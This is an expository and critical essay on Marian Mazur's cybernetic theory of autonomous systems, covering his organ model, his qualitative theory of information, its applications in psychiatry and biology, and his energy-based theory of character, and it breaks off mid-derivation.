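# Marian Mazur's cybernetic theory of autonomous systems

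## Mazur's career and the 1966 model of an autonomous system

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living organisms and societies. Cyberneticians usually date the field from 1948, when the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*. *Filozoficzne aspekty cybernetyki* (Lubański, 1973) traces the word to Plato but begins the field's history with Wiener's book. Marian Mazur (1909–1983), a Polish electrical engineer, developed his own version of cybernetics, centred on what he came to call autonomous systems. These are things, including people, that control themselves and resist losing the ability to do so.

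Mazur defines a system as a set of elements and the relations between them. Control is behaviour by one system that brings about intended changes in another system or in itself, as when a driver steers a car. Feedback occurs when the effects of a system's behaviour return to it as input. For example, the driver sees the car drift and turns the wheel, which changes what the driver sees next. Homeostasis, a term from the American physiologist Walter Cannon, means keeping inner conditions such as body temperature steady while conditions outside change.

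### An engineer's route to cybernetics

Mazur qualified as an electrical engineer at 25. According to *Education in Cybernetic Illumination by Marian Mazur* (Budajczak, 2021), he then served a year in the army and took charge of the electrical measurement laboratory at the State Telecommunications Institute. He had to build the laboratory from nothing. In 1937 he developed a theory of automatic telephone connections and a working laboratory model, but the outbreak of war cut short the pilot installation.

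Mazur began his theory of self-controlling systems in 1942, six years before Wiener's book, during the German occupation in which his mother died in Auschwitz. The first long manuscript was destroyed in the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, in which Mazur took an active part. Because it is lost, nobody can check how much of the later theory it contained.

After the war he helped the industry ministry develop the western lands that Poland had gained from Germany, and then turned to electrothermics, the engineering of electric heating. He became a professor in 1954, and an international committee on the subject elected him chairman. Budajczak attributes the change of field to politics, since the communist authorities regarded cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. That can account for only part of the delay. The field had no name before 1948, and by 1955 the official line was softening. That year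 Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Alexei Lyapunov published the paper that Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, presents as the first favourable treatment of cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press. Mazur's book appeared eleven years later. He spent some of that time standardising engineers' vocabulary, and published a book on technical terminology in 1961. He carried the habit into his theory, in which nearly every part has a special name and a stipulated definition.

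### Publication and reception

Mazur first published the theory in *Cybernetyczna teoria układów samodzielnych* (1966), a 228-page book from the state scientific publisher in Warsaw. The title means roughly "a cybernetic theory of independent systems". Mazur later replaced *układ samodzielny* with *system autonomiczny*, hence the English "autonomous system". Between 1965 and 1967, he also presented his ideas to a wider public in a series of articles on schools in the weekly *Argumenty*.

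Mazur's *Concept of autonomous system and problem of equivalence of machine to man* (1968), six pages in the proceedings of that year's world congress of philosophy, gave philosophers an early account of the theory in English. In an early use in Polish economics, Piotrowski's *Modele zarządzania przedsiębiorstwem socjalistycznym w świetle cybernetyki* drew on the "cybernetic theory of independent and self-steering systems", together with schemes by other Polish economists, to represent the socialist enterprise as a system. Piotrowski valued cybernetic schemes because they let an analyst set out the tangled processes inside a firm in a form that is easier to study. This modest use does not depend on the theory being true of anything in particular.

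Decades later, *The forgotten Genius. Prof. Marian Mazur and the Polish School of Cybernetics* (Pawlak, 2020) described the theory of 1966 and the information theory that followed in 1970 as groundbreaking worldwide. Budajczak also calls the 1966 book "groundbreaking", but in the same article describes Mazur as almost forgotten. These descriptions are hard to reconcile if groundbreaking work is work that others build on. *Exploring the connections between dissociation and psychosis* (Szymańska, 2024) lists applications of the model to society, education, temperament and depressive personality, all by Polish authors. The model's reception and use do not show whether it is any good.

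### What makes a system autonomous

In his 1976 book, Mazur defines an autonomous system as one that has the ability to control and the ability to counteract the loss of that ability. Biernacka, Obidziński and Zaborek (2023) follow this definition in *Charakter w perspektywie psychocybernetycznej* and conclude that such a system changes itself to keep controlling itself, and so lasts in its surroundings as long as it can.

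A thermostat has something like the ability to control. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a switch compares it with a setting, and the heater goes on or off. The warmed air then reaches the sensor, closing the feedback loop. But the thermostat does nothing about threats to its own operation. It stops if someone cuts the current, and if dust clogs the sensor, it keeps switching at the wrong temperatures until a person cleans it. A person also chose the setting of 20 degrees for their own reasons, and it does not benefit the thermostat.

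To survive, an animal has to find its own energy and avoid or repair damage to its capacity to act, and it controls its surroundings partly for this purpose. Wilsz (2018), in *Zachowania jednostki w sytuacjach zagrożenia w kontekście doznawanych emocji*, describes an autonomous system as one that controls itself and its surroundings "in its own interest". She writes that it can do so because it has control properties that do not depend on what the surroundings do to it.

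An autonomous system must counteract the loss of its ability to control, so its controller is one of the things it must control. The definition does not specify how much counteracting is enough. A cleaning robot that drives back to its charger counteracts one way of losing control but not most others, so either autonomy comes in degrees or the definition needs a threshold.

Mazur reasoned from this general definition to particular systems. In a passage of the 1976 book that Szymańska quotes, he wrote that the question had been "not 'what is a human' but 'what must a human be?'" Whatever follows from the postulates must hold for every autonomous system, so if people satisfy the postulates, a theorist can draw conclusions about them without having to observe them first. Wilsz, citing Mazur, counts people as autonomous systems because a person can control himself and counteract the loss of control,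 can keep his functional equilibrium (roughly, the condition in which control can continue) while the surroundings change, strives to go on existing, and acts in his own interest.

This argument is valid, but its premises about people may be false. Hunger strikers and parents who run into burning houses do not obviously strive to go on existing. A defender could answer that counteracting a loss does not always mean preventing it, which seems fair. A defender could also say that a person's interest includes more than survival, but then "own interest" may cover whatever anyone does, and nothing about people follows from it. Węgrzyn (2013), in *Modelowanie systemów autonomicznych i optymalizacja ich sposobów na przetrwanie*, holds that Mazur's model represents how all living systems work, but cautions that cybernetic models in general omit some aspects of reality and have some properties that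 correspond to nothing in it.

### Six organs on two paths

A system that controls itself must take in information, process it and act. To last, it must also take in and store energy. Mazur assigned each of these functions to an "organ", meaning whatever parts perform the function, even if they are scattered through the body. Biernacka and colleagues arranged the six organs along two paths.

On the information path, receptors take in information from the surroundings, as eyes and ears do. The correlator, roughly the counterpart of the brain, stores and processes it. The homeostat counteracts flows of information and energy that could upset the system's control of itself.

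On the energy path, alimentators take in energy; in an animal these would be the mouth, gut and lungs. The accumulator stores and processes the energy. Effectors, such as muscles, act on the surroundings.

The same object can enter by either path. Biernacka and colleagues give the example of a tasty morsel: its smell is information for the receptors, and once eaten it is energy in the accumulator. ("Information" has a technical meaning for Mazur, a relation between messages at the same point of a control path.)

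The two paths cannot run separately. Effectors draw their energy from the accumulator and their direction from the correlator, and a correlator without any signal about the reserves would set off movements for which the body lacked the power. The homeostat joins the paths, and Wilsz describes four actions that meet in it. Emotion is the correlator's action on the homeostat, and reflection is the homeostat's action on the correlator. On the energy side, load is the accumulator's action on the homeostat, and tension is the homeostat's action on the accumulator. Reflection depends on both emotion and load, and so does tension:

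reflection = f(emotion, load)

tension = g(emotion, load)

In the model, this is how a shortage of energy affects thought and how a frightening sight affects the body's use of energy. The scheme specifies what depends on what, but not the shape of f and g, or even whether a heavier load makes reflection stronger or weaker.

Later users disagree about what some of these terms refer to. Wilsz uses "load" for the internal action of one organ on another. Szymańska uses it for external pressures and stimuli that the accumulator must process, and likens it to stress. Budajczak takes the homeostat to be the set of mechanisms that keep the body in dynamic internal balance, while Szymańska compares it to the regulatory mechanisms of the ego. Mazur defined his organs by function, so the model allows each of these readings. But two authors who apply the homeostat may then be writing about different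 things, and the success of one application would be poor evidence for the other.

### Inside the correlator

Mazur described the correlator's structure in more detail, using terms from his own field, electrical engineering. Each terminal has a potential, like a point in an electric circuit, and "correlational power" flows between the terminals. Szymańska describes the correlator as having two inputs and two outputs.

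| Centre | Potential | Role | Neighbouring organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Receptor potential, $V_r$ | Input | Receptors |
| Reflective | Homeostatic potential, $V_h$ | Input | Homeostat |
| Decision-making | Effector potential, $V_e$ | Output | Effectors |
| Emotional | Perturbation potential, $V_p$ | Output | Homeostat |

Two inputs and two outputs allow four routes. Power passing from $V_r$ to $V_e$ produces an immediate reaction to a stimulus. Power passing from $V_r$ to $V_p$ generates emotion, in which something perceived changes the potential that the correlator applies to the homeostat. The route from $V_h$ to $V_e$ carries what Szymańska calls thought-decision processes, in which reflection influences what the effectors do. The fourth possible route, from $V_h$ to $V_p$, would return the homeostat's influence to the homeostat through whatever the correlator has stored.

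Two links outside the correlator complete the wiring. The homeostat responds to $V_p$ by changing $V_h$. The effectors change the surroundings, and with them what reaches the receptors and sets $V_r$. Put together, the four routes and the two links form exactly three closed loops, which is presumably why Wilsz builds her account of behaviour on three "correlation circuits":

- $V_r$ → $V_e$ → surroundings → $V_r$. This loop bypasses the homeostat, and fast habitual reactions would run on it.
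- $V_p$ → homeostat → $V_h$ → $V_p$. This one needs nothing from outside once it is going, as when a person lies awake and broods.
- $V_r$ → $V_p$ → homeostat → $V_h$ → $V_e$ → surroundings → $V_r$. Here perception stirs emotion, emotion prompts reflection, and reflection leads to a decision that alters what the system perceives next.

### One stimulus through the loop

For example, a hungry fox comes upon a dead deer with a wolf close by. Before the fox sees either animal, hours without food have drained its accumulator and so changed the load on its homeostat. The homeostat is already affecting the correlator through $V_h$, and the fox is searching.

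Light from the carcass and the wolf reaches the fox's eyes, and $V_r$ rises. Some of the power goes directly to the decision-making centre, and the fox takes a step towards the meat. Some goes to the emotional centre through traces that earlier meetings with wolves have left in the correlator, and $V_p$ rises. Mazur calls this a disturbing emotion, which would ordinarily be called fear.

The rise in $V_p$ and the load from the depleted accumulator now both act on the homeostat. It first changes the tension it puts on the accumulator, which in a real fox might correspond to a release of stored sugar into the blood. It then acts on the correlator, changing $V_h$. This affects $V_e$ and interrupts the step that the direct route had begun, so the fox stops and then circles downwind.

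The new position brings new stimuli. If the wolf wanders off, $V_p$ falls, which counts as a relieving emotion. The fox goes to the carcass and eats. Energy enters through the alimentators, the accumulator fills, and the load on the homeostat eases.

If the wolf stays, the model allows the fox to wait, leave or, if it is hungry enough, dash in. Predicting which it will do requires knowing the values of the potentials and the functions f and g. Even without numbers, the connections in the diagram imply that hunger and fear must meet in one place before the fox makes a considered move. They also imply that the same wolf can affect a starved fox and a fed one differently, which a naturalist would have said without the diagram.

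### Is "emotion" explained or renamed?

In that story, the fox's fear appeared as a rise in the perturbation potential, $V_p$. On a page of the 1966 book that Wilsz quotes, Mazur writes that "we shall call" emotions disturbing if they consist in a rise of this potential ($\Delta V_p > 0$) and relieving if they consist in a fall ($\Delta V_p < 0$). These are definitions, so no experiment could refute them, and attaching the word "emotion" to a variable does not explain why anyone feels afraid.

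Wilsz adds falsifiable claims. She identifies disturbing emotions with unpleasant ones such as anger, sadness and frustration, and relieving emotions with joy, relief and happiness. She also holds that an emotion is stronger the greater the disturbance of equilibrium, or the more intense the return to it. If emotion consists in a change of potential, it should fade when the potential stops changing. Wilsz accepts this for the pleasant emotions. She says that arousal subsides once a person has reached equilibrium, and that the person may then deliberately upset it to enjoy returning to it. This would help explain why people climb mountains and watch horror films.

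But the same reasoning should apply to unpleasant emotions, where it looks less plausible. A disturbance that stayed high and constant should stop hurting, yet long grief and chronic anxiety seem to be counterexamples. A defender could reply that in such cases $V_p$ keeps changing, driven by the inner loop through the homeostat, but this is a further hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

These definitions also have too few variables. They distinguish emotions only by the direction and size of the change in $V_p$. Anger and sadness both count as rises in $V_p$, yet an angry person tends to attack and a sad one to withdraw. The difference must lie elsewhere in the correlator, in something the definitions leave out.

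Measurement is the harder problem. An engineer can measure the potential at a point in a circuit with a meter, but there is no comparable instrument for measuring $V_p$ in a brain. If the observer has to infer the disturbance from the emotion, the claim that disturbance produces emotion is circular. Wilsz argues that psychology, as an empirical science, has no access to the control process inside a person, that nobody can decipher an inner mechanism from observations, and that only cybernetics can explain behaviour. But if observation cannot reveal the mechanism, it cannot confirm Mazur's diagram of it either. In any case, psychologists routinely infer hidden processes from reaction times, errors and bodily measurements, and then test those inferences against new behaviour. Szymańska more cautiously describes her own psychological model, which is built on Mazur's system, as theoretical and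 in need of empirical validation.

The central idea also appears in psychology. Kazimierz Obuchowski, one of the psychologists Wilsz quotes, describes emotions in their original form as simply a state of the organism that signals a disturbance of homeostasis. This is very close to Mazur's concept of a disturbing emotion, except that it does not include the circuit.

The circuit adds a claim about causal order. Emotion acts on the homeostat, combines there with load, and then affects the body through tension and decisions through reflection. This claim is testable in principle. For instance, damage that cut the link from the homeostat back to the correlator should leave a frightened animal's bodily arousal in place, but the fear should no longer affect its decisions. The charge of mere renaming therefore seems right about Mazur's definitions of emotion but too harsh on his diagram, which at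 least outlines an explanation. To make that explanation work, someone would have to find the quantities in a real nervous system that correspond to the potentials.

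## The 1970 theory of information and the model's use in psychiatry and biology

Mazur gave his full account of the information that flows through his model in *Jakościowa teoria informacji* ("Qualitative theory of information", 1970). "Qualitative" contrasts his theory with that of the American engineer Claude Shannon, which measures how much information a message carries.

### What Shannon's measure leaves out

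Shannon's measure starts from a complete list of possible messages and their probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The average amount of information, or entropy, is

$$H = -(p_1 \log_2 p_1 + \dots + p_n \log_2 p_n)$$

and its unit is the bit. With two equally likely messages, each probability is ½ and $H$ is 1. If a patient had an even chance of surviving an operation, a telegram giving the outcome carries one bit, and so does a report of a coin toss.

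Lubański (1974), in *O pojęciu informacji*, points out that Shannon's theory measures amounts of information without dealing with what information is, and that it works only where there is a complete set of probabilities. Strzelecki (2014), in *Jakościowa teoria informacji a koncepcje prawdy*, cites Mazur's examples of a map and the sentence "It is now 1968". Mazur argued that both undoubtedly contain information, but that nobody can use Shannon's theory to work out how much.

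That seems too strong. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the possible maps can calculate a number of bits, although the number depends on which other maps they consider possible. Mazur's complaint that the number leaves out what the map shows is more convincing. Shannon would hardly have objected to it. He called his work a theory of communication and deliberately set meaning aside, because an engineer has to transmit a telegram correctly whatever its subject.

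### Information runs across the path, code along it

Mazur builds his definition from the control path, the system through which one system acts on another. A message is a physical state in a control path that differs in a definite way from another physical state in that path. Messages at the output of the source are called originals, and those at the input of the receiver are called images.

Mazur defines information as the transformation of one message into another at the same place in the path, for example one original into another original. A code transforms a message into the one that arises from it further along the path, for example an original into its image.

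Take two roads, 20 km and 50 km long, which a mapmaker draws as lines of 2 cm and 5 cm:

| | First road | Second road | Information (across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 20 km | 50 km | multiply by 2.5 |
| Images | 2 cm | 5 cm | multiply by 2.5 |
| Code (along) | divide by 1,000,000 | divide by 1,000,000 | |

The map shortens both roads but preserves the relation between their lengths, so a reader who has never seen either road can tell that the second is two and a half times as long as the first. To get the length in kilometres, the reader compares a road with the scale bar, and this too uses a relation between two things on the map. Mazur treats dates in the same way. In Strzelecki's version of his example, "It is 2014", the first message is one year, the transformation is "multiply by 2014", and the second message is the year 2014.

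The example also shows that the definition is loose. Strzelecki notes that there may be infinitely many ways to get from one message to another. One can get from 20 km to 50 km by multiplying by 2.5 or by adding 30 km, and on the map the second operation becomes "add 3 cm". The map preserves ratios but not differences, so whether the information has stayed "the same" depends on which operation the analyst means.

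### Faithful and false informing

Mazur calls the whole process informing, which he defines as the transformation of information in the originals into information in the images. If the information is the same in both, as with the two roads, he calls it transinforming. Some cases of transinforming need no change of scale. A posted letter reaches the reader as the same sheet of paper, and a tracing of a technical drawing is a separate copy equal to the original.

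Informing can go wrong in several ways, which Mazur distinguishes by what happens to the code chains, the chains that link each original to its image. Lubański's article sets out the definitions, and faults on a map fit them as follows:

| Fault on the map | Code chain | Mazur's type |
|---|---|---|
| Two towns share one symbol | Two originals, one image | Dissimulating pseudoinforming |
| One town appears as two | One original, two images | Simulating pseudoinforming |
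| A village is missing | An original without an image | Dissimulating disinforming |
| A village is invented | An image without an original | Simulating disinforming |

Suppose a mapmaker marks two towns, one 4 km east of the other, with a single dot. The map no longer shows the relation between the towns, and a reader who hears that a doctor lives at the dot cannot tell which town to visit. Similarly, in Lubański's medical example, different diseases may produce the same symptom, so the symptom alone does not show which disease a patient has.

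A reader cannot tell a village omitted from a map from empty land, because both appear as blank paper. If the map shows an invented village, it gives distances and directions to a place that does not exist, and a driver who follows them arrives at a field.

Lubański finds three of Mazur's types of informing in a court witness's oath. The witness promises to transinform by telling the truth, to avoid dissimulating disinforming by telling the whole truth, and to avoid simulating disinforming by telling nothing but the truth.

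Mazur's definitions do not mention intention, so plays and films count as simulating disinforming, along with forged signatures and false fire alarms. A road atlas that leaves out footpaths also disinforms, even though drivers don't need them. The types describe how a set of images departs from its originals, but someone still has to decide whether the departure matters for the purpose at hand. Shannon's measure does not describe the kind of departure. A merged dot and a missing village might involve the same loss in bits, but a mapmaker would have to correct them differently.

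### Counting information

Mazur also connected his theory to Shannon's by counting. Suppose that a list contains eight villages and someone has to identify one of them. Checking them one at a time can take anything from one step to seven. In general it takes between 1 and $n-1$ steps for $n$ messages, so the number is fixed only when $n = 2$. Halving the list each time always takes three steps, and 3 is $\log_2 8$. If $D$ is the average number of pieces of information needed to describe a message and $H$ the average number needed to identify it, Mazur's result is

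$$H = \log_2 D$$

Lubański took this to mean that Mazur's theory is a kind of generalisation of Shannon's, because one can count the describing pieces even where probabilities make no sense. The theory seems to add less than this suggests. For equally likely messages, the logarithm of their number is the measure that Ralph Hartley proposed in 1928. For messages that are not equally likely, the formula matches Shannon's only if the average behind $D$ is weighted by their probabilities.

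### Objections and reception

In a 1974 review, Lubański praised the theory's precision and range of concepts, but he thought that its many small definitions obscured the main idea and that some of the proofs were too simple to be worth printing. He also noticed that Mazur never defined "transforming", although the definition of informing depends on it.

His main objection was that Mazur had defined how someone obtains or transmits information, while the word ordinarily refers to content. Mazur's definition covers neither the meaning of a message nor a conscious sender or receiver. Four years later, in *Człowiek, system, informacja*, Lubański (1978) called it the fullest attempt so far to define information, but repeated the objection.

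Strzelecki asks whether the theory can accommodate truth. Defining received information as true when it is identical with the information sent is not enough, because the sentence "It is 2014" contains the same transformation in any year, so checking it requires something beyond the relation between messages. In another of his examples, a resident notices that a light has been on for ten minutes in an empty room and announces it. An automatic system then makes the same announcement through a loudspeaker. Strzelecki holds that only the resident has made a judgment, and that under Mazur's theory the two cases do not differ in any important way. This may not matter to an engineer, but the theory cannot serve as an account of knowledge unless someone adds to it.

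It is also difficult to say what counts as a message. Strzelecki imagines two Polish philosophers talking within earshot of other people. A listener who cannot tell the sounds apart receives no messages. A layman catches a few, another philosopher catches them all, and a speech therapist notices pronunciation faults that the others ignore. Since the sound waves are the same for everyone, a message must depend on what the receiver can distinguish and not just on a physical state, but the definition leaves the receiver out.

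### Kępiński's information metabolism

An organism takes in energy from its surroundings, transforms it and gives some of it back. Antoni Kępiński, a psychiatrist in Kraków, held that it exchanges signals with its surroundings in a comparable way, and he called this exchange information metabolism. Bielecki (2016), in *Cybernetyczna analiza zjawiska życia*, summarises the central thesis that information processing in living things is inseparable from biochemical change and matters more in more complex organisms.

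Kępiński's theory resembles Mazur's model, and he may have borrowed from it. Bielecki states that the two theories arose independently in Poland at the turn of the 1960s and 1970s, but he gives no supporting evidence such as letters or drafts. The earliest of Kępiński's texts that Bielecki cites appeared in 1970, so Kępiński could have read Mazur's 1966 book. Both men could also have drawn on the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose introduction to cybernetics had reached a second Polish edition by 1963.

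The content of the theories weakly suggests that they were developed independently. Mazur's model has separate paths for information and energy, whereas Kępiński started from the premise that the two are inseparable. It is therefore reasonable to accept Bielecki's statement for now, and a claim that Kępiński got the idea from Mazur would need separate evidence, such as a citation.

### A definition of life

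Bielecki combined the two theories to repair Bernard Korzeniewski's definition of life. Korzeniewski defines a living individual as a network of negative feedbacks, which keep it in existence, subordinated to a positive feedback, which makes it multiply. Bielecki objects that "subordinated" is not a cybernetic term and that the definition omits the parts that the feedbacks connect. The definition also oddly excludes a worker ant but includes a hypothetical self-maintaining industrial system that Korzeniewski himself described.

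Bielecki took Mazur's six organs and added three more, because the six do not cover growth, repair and reproduction: an absorber that takes in matter, a creator that uses it to build, repair and copy the system, and an expeller that removes waste. The added organs form a third path, for matter, beside those for information and energy. The homeostat keeps all three paths in balance through negative feedback.

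He used Kępiński's thesis to develop a second condition, that a living system cannot process any one of information, energy and matter without processing the other two. He argues that an organism encodes information in changes to its structure, whereas recording data on a computer disk changes the magnetisation of a region but not its structure. He calls a system that meets both conditions an *aliwon*.

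The smallest known aliwon is a prokaryotic cell, such as a bacterium. A virus does not qualify because it has no accumulator, and a growing crystal does not qualify because its structure is static. Autonomous robots have the organs of Mazur's original model but are not alive. An aliwon does not have to reproduce, so sterile worker ants can still qualify.

The second condition matters more than the first but is less secure. A rewritable DVD stores data by switching spots of material between a crystalline and a disordered state, which is a change of structure. Bielecki can answer that an organism's information lies in a continuing process, while a disc is inactive once written. But then the test for life is the kind of process, and "irreducible" needs a sharper definition before anyone could apply it to an unfamiliar case. Bielecki also criticises Korzeniewski for trying to identify the fundamental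 properties of life when the only known examples come from Earth, but the aliwon has the same problem.

### The smallest autonomous system

Węgrzyn instead asks how much of Mazur's model one could remove. He begins with a "black box" that has one input and one output, and measures energy in grains, the smallest portions that an observer can detect. The output must be at least one grain above the surroundings to act on them, and the input must be one grain above the output for energy to flow from input to output. The smallest box therefore needs two grains, loses one in operation and passes one on.

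He then builds a homeostat from four such boxes, wired so that two grains arriving at one input leave as one grain at each output. The elements can hold a little energy, so he drops the separate accumulator. He also merges the receptor and alimentator with what follows them and moves the effector into the surroundings. This leaves two elements, each of which sends half of what it receives to the other and uses the remaining half to act on the surroundings.

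Węgrzyn suggests that the bonds between DNA bases have a similar form and that the bonds in benzene work in a similar way. He also extends the "half principle" to marriage and to relations between citizens and the state. He offers no measurements for these analogies.

The pair is probably not autonomous in Mazur's sense. Its elements smooth out fluctuations by sharing their supply evenly, but neither does anything to restore the supply if it stops. Węgrzyn concedes that the system may be unable to learn, but replies that what it "knows" is enough for it. Bielecki starts from the same diagram but disagrees with Węgrzyn about which parts a system can do without. He argues that a virus, lacking an accumulator, is not autonomous.

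### Does dissociation come before psychosis?

Szymańska applies the model to two psychiatric conditions, dissociation and psychosis. Dissociation is a loss of integration among thoughts, feelings, memories and perceptions, as when people feel detached from their own bodies. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, with symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations.

Her argument depends on the homeostat opposing the correlator. The homeostat lowers the potential of the reflective centre, $V_h$, when the potential of the emotional centre, $V_p$, is high, and raises it when $V_p$ is low. Normally a distressing event raises both the sensory potential, $V_r$, and $V_p$, so the homeostat lowers $V_h$ and the person calms down.

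If something resists the flow of power from the sensory centre to the emotional one, the person registers the event without fully feeling it. $V_r$ is then high but $V_p$ stays low, and Szymańska identifies this gap with dissociation. The homeostat reacts to the low $V_p$ by raising $V_h$ and the tension on the accumulator, which she interprets as intense thinking and bodily tension. If the gap is very large, $V_h$ climbs until thoughts race, a state she connects with delusions and hallucinations. On this account, dissociation may precede psychosis, and therapy should help patients tolerate the feelings they have blocked.

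Szymańska has no patient data, and the order of events follows largely from how she matches psychiatric terms to the model. She uses "dissociation" for the gap and "psychosis" for an extreme reaction to it, so dissociation has to come first in any psychosis that arises this way. The model cannot show that real psychoses arise this way.

The theory also needs to specify how large the gap must be, or what else must be present, for psychosis to develop. Szymańska accepts that everyone is somewhat dissociated, because Mazur held that every regulator ignores disturbances below a certain size, but most people do not become psychotic. Without measuring any potentials, researchers could begin by following people at risk of psychosis and recording whether dissociation appears first and whether its severity predicts who falls ill. Many cases of psychosis with no earlier dissociation would count against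 the proposed route as a general explanation.

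## The 1976 theory of character and a test of it

Szymańska used Mazur's model to explain how a mind can break down. In his best-known book, *Cybernetics and character* (1976), Mazur had used it to explain ordinary differences between people, such as why one person saves money and another spends it. The corrected and enlarged second edition, *Cybernetyka i charakter* (Mazur, 1996), appeared thirteen years after his death.

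### What counts as character

Experience changes some of a person's control properties, as when a clerk learns French or stops trusting a colleague. Mazur calls a property rigid if the surroundings cannot change it except by damaging the person, and he defines character as the set of a person's rigid control properties. This leaves out much of what parents and teachers mean by the word. If honesty comes from upbringing, it is not part of character in Mazur's sense.

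The definition makes character permanent by stipulation. If therapy made a timid man bold, Mazur could say that timidity had never been part of the man's character. Only observation can show whether any trait that people care about is rigid.

Mazur distinguishes the level of a character from its dynamism. Level describes the correlator and has three components. Capacity is how much the correlator can hold, and Mazur equates it with intelligence. Registration is how readily passing signals leave a trace in the correlator, and he equates it with quickness to learn. Preference is the correlator's bias towards some kinds of information over others, and he equates it with talent. A musician, for example, might have a strong preference for sound and an average capacity.

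Dynamism concerns energy. Two equally intelligent accountants can differ in it, and Mazur thought the difference would show in how they spend money, follow rules and pass their evenings.

### Power, growth and ageing

Mazur derives dynamism from the power that a system handles, meaning its energy per unit of time. In the formulas that Biernacka and colleagues take from the 1976 book, total power is

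$$P = vac$$

where $c$ is the amount of material in the system (its mass), $a$ is the quality of that material, and $v$ is the power per unit of mass. Part of this power only covers losses, as when a sleeping person burns energy to keep warm. With $w$ as the loss per unit of mass, the losses are

$$P_0 = wc$$

and the system can use whatever remains, its disposable power:

$$P_d = P - P_0 = (va - w)c$$

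If a body handles 100 watts and loses 70, it has 30 watts for acting on the world and finding its next meal.

Mass and quality both change over a lifetime. Mass grows quickly at first and then levels off towards a limit, $c_g$. Quality starts at $a_0$ and falls by the same proportion every year:

$$c = c_g(1 - e^{-Ct}) \qquad a = a_0e^{-At}$$

Here $t$ is age, $C$ is the growth coefficient and $A$ is the ageing coefficient. Dynamism is the logarithm of their ratio:

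$$D = \log\frac{C}{A}$$

It is positive if the system grows faster than it ages, zero if the two coefficients are equal, and negative if ageing is faster.

Putting the growth and ageing formulas into $P = vac$ gives a curve that rises and then falls. At the top, the gain from growth exactly offsets the loss of quality, so $Ce^{-Ct} = A(1 - e^{-Ct})$. Solving for $t$ gives the age of greatest total power:

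$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + C/A)}{C}$$

The table compares two people who age at the same rate, $A = 0.02$ a year, but grow at different rates. For both, losses per unit of mass are assumed to be a fifth of the power per unit of mass at birth. All the numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| | $C = 0.2$ | $C = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamism | Positive | Zero |
| Total power peaks | About 12 years | About 35 years |
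| Disposable power peaks | About 11 years | About 26 years |
| Disposable power runs out | About 80 years | About 80 years |

Disposable power peaks before total power because a growing body also loses more power. Disposable power runs out when $va = w$, which represents death in the model. The age of death depends on $A$ but not on $C$, so faster growth in the model brings the peak forward without shortening life.

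Biernacka and colleagues make some slips in presenting these formulas. In one list, they call $C$ the ageing coefficient and $A$ the growth coefficient, the reverse of their roles in the equations. They also give the condition at death as $P_d = P_0$, although by their own formulas $P_d$ is then zero and $P$ equals $P_0$. Their English abstract also inverts the ratio.

A more serious problem is that, if $c$ is literally body mass, the formulas themselves give practically everyone positive dynamism and leave most of Mazur's classes empty. Suppose that a young woman has reached 95 per cent of her full adult mass by the age of 18. Her $C$ is then about 0.17. For her dynamism to be zero or negative, her $A$ would have to be at least as large, and the quality of her tissues would have to halve about every four years, leaving a twentieth of it by 18. A defender could say that "material" means something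 other than flesh, perhaps the working tissue of the correlator. That may be right, but someone would then have to explain how to measure its mass.

### The five classes

Mazur divides the scale of dynamism into five classes. Exodynamic people, at the positive end, have a surplus of energy and need to disperse it. Endodynamic people, at the negative end, have a deficit and conserve what they can. Static people disperse about as much as they accumulate. Mazur counts children as exodynamic. Since any autonomous system can have dynamism, the scale could extend to animals and even plants.

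He attached 35 statements to the classes, each describing how some aspect of behaviour changes along the scale, and he left the list open. Biernacka and colleagues give these examples:

| Class | Energy | Way of life | Principles | Possessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exodynamic | Disperses everything | Exuberant | Capricious | Extravagant |
| Exostatic | Disperses much, accumulates little | Varied | Individualist | Generous |
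| Static | Disperses as much as it accumulates | Regular | Principled | Thrifty |
| Endostatic | Disperses little, accumulates much | Comfortable | Flexible | Stingy |
| Endodynamic | Accumulates everything | Calm | Arbitrary | Greedy |

Many readers will recognise someone they know in a row of this table, which is a reason for caution, because people also recognise themselves in horoscopes. A researcher can check whether the traits in a row occur together, but whether energy produces them is a separate question.

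### From energy to money

The statements about way of life follow fairly naturally from the energy balance. A child with energy to spare runs about, and someone with little sits down. The statements about possessions need a further step, because a person can squander money while conserving energy, or the reverse.

Mikke (2005), in *Prawo w Cyberlandii*, an article for lawyers, explains the missing step as Mazur's followers understand it. An endodynamic person has a deficit that food cannot make up for, and compensates with "sociological power", meaning money or rule over other people. Mikke says many historical figures sought power because they needed it to keep their inner equilibrium.

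Money does replace bodily power when an old man who can no longer carry coal pays someone to carry it. This explains why a weak person would find money useful, but Mazur claims more than that. Someone with energy to spare could use it to earn a fortune and keep it, and $P_d = (va - w)c$ does not imply that surplus power must go into spending money rather than acquiring it. Mazur's argument also implies something researchers could test, that people should become greedier during a long illness, when their disposable power falls, and more generous as they recover.

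Attitudes to principles are even harder to derive. Capricious and arbitrary people, at opposite ends of the scale, both bend rules to suit themselves, while the static person in the middle keeps them. For the formulas to explain this, an energy surplus and an energy deficit would both have to undermine respect for rules, in different ways, and a balance would have to support it. One could suppose that balanced people like rules because rules preserve balance, but this does not follow from the formulas.

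The descriptions of character can be useful without the physics. Sadowski (2003), in *Dynamism of character in Shakespeare's mature tragedies*, uses a systems theory of this kind to analyse the leading figures of *Hamlet*, *Othello*, *King Lear* and *Macbeth*. A critic who calls Hamlet static or exodynamic is going by what he says and does, since a fictional character has no body mass or tissue decay to measure. Psychologists who apply the classes to living people have so far also gone by what those people say and do.

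### Why would dynamism fall with age?

Mazur held that dynamism declines over life, from exodynamism in childhood towards endodynamism in old age. This decline is compatible with his definition of character, since ageing comes from within and not from the surroundings, but it contradicts his formula. If $C$ and $A$ are constants, so is $\log(C/A)$, and a child with positive dynamism would keep the same dynamism until death.

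Biernacka and colleagues cite the 1976 book for the claim but give no mechanism for it. They add that Mazur let the speed of decline differ between people, so that some never become endodynamic and others do so while fairly young. Mikke likewise says that exceptions to the age pattern are not rare. Almost no single case could therefore refute the claim, and it can be tested only with averages over many people.

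One possible repair is to replace the constant $C$ with the rate at which the system is growing at the moment, as a proportion of its present mass. From Mazur's growth formula, that rate is

$$\frac{C}{e^{Ct} - 1}$$

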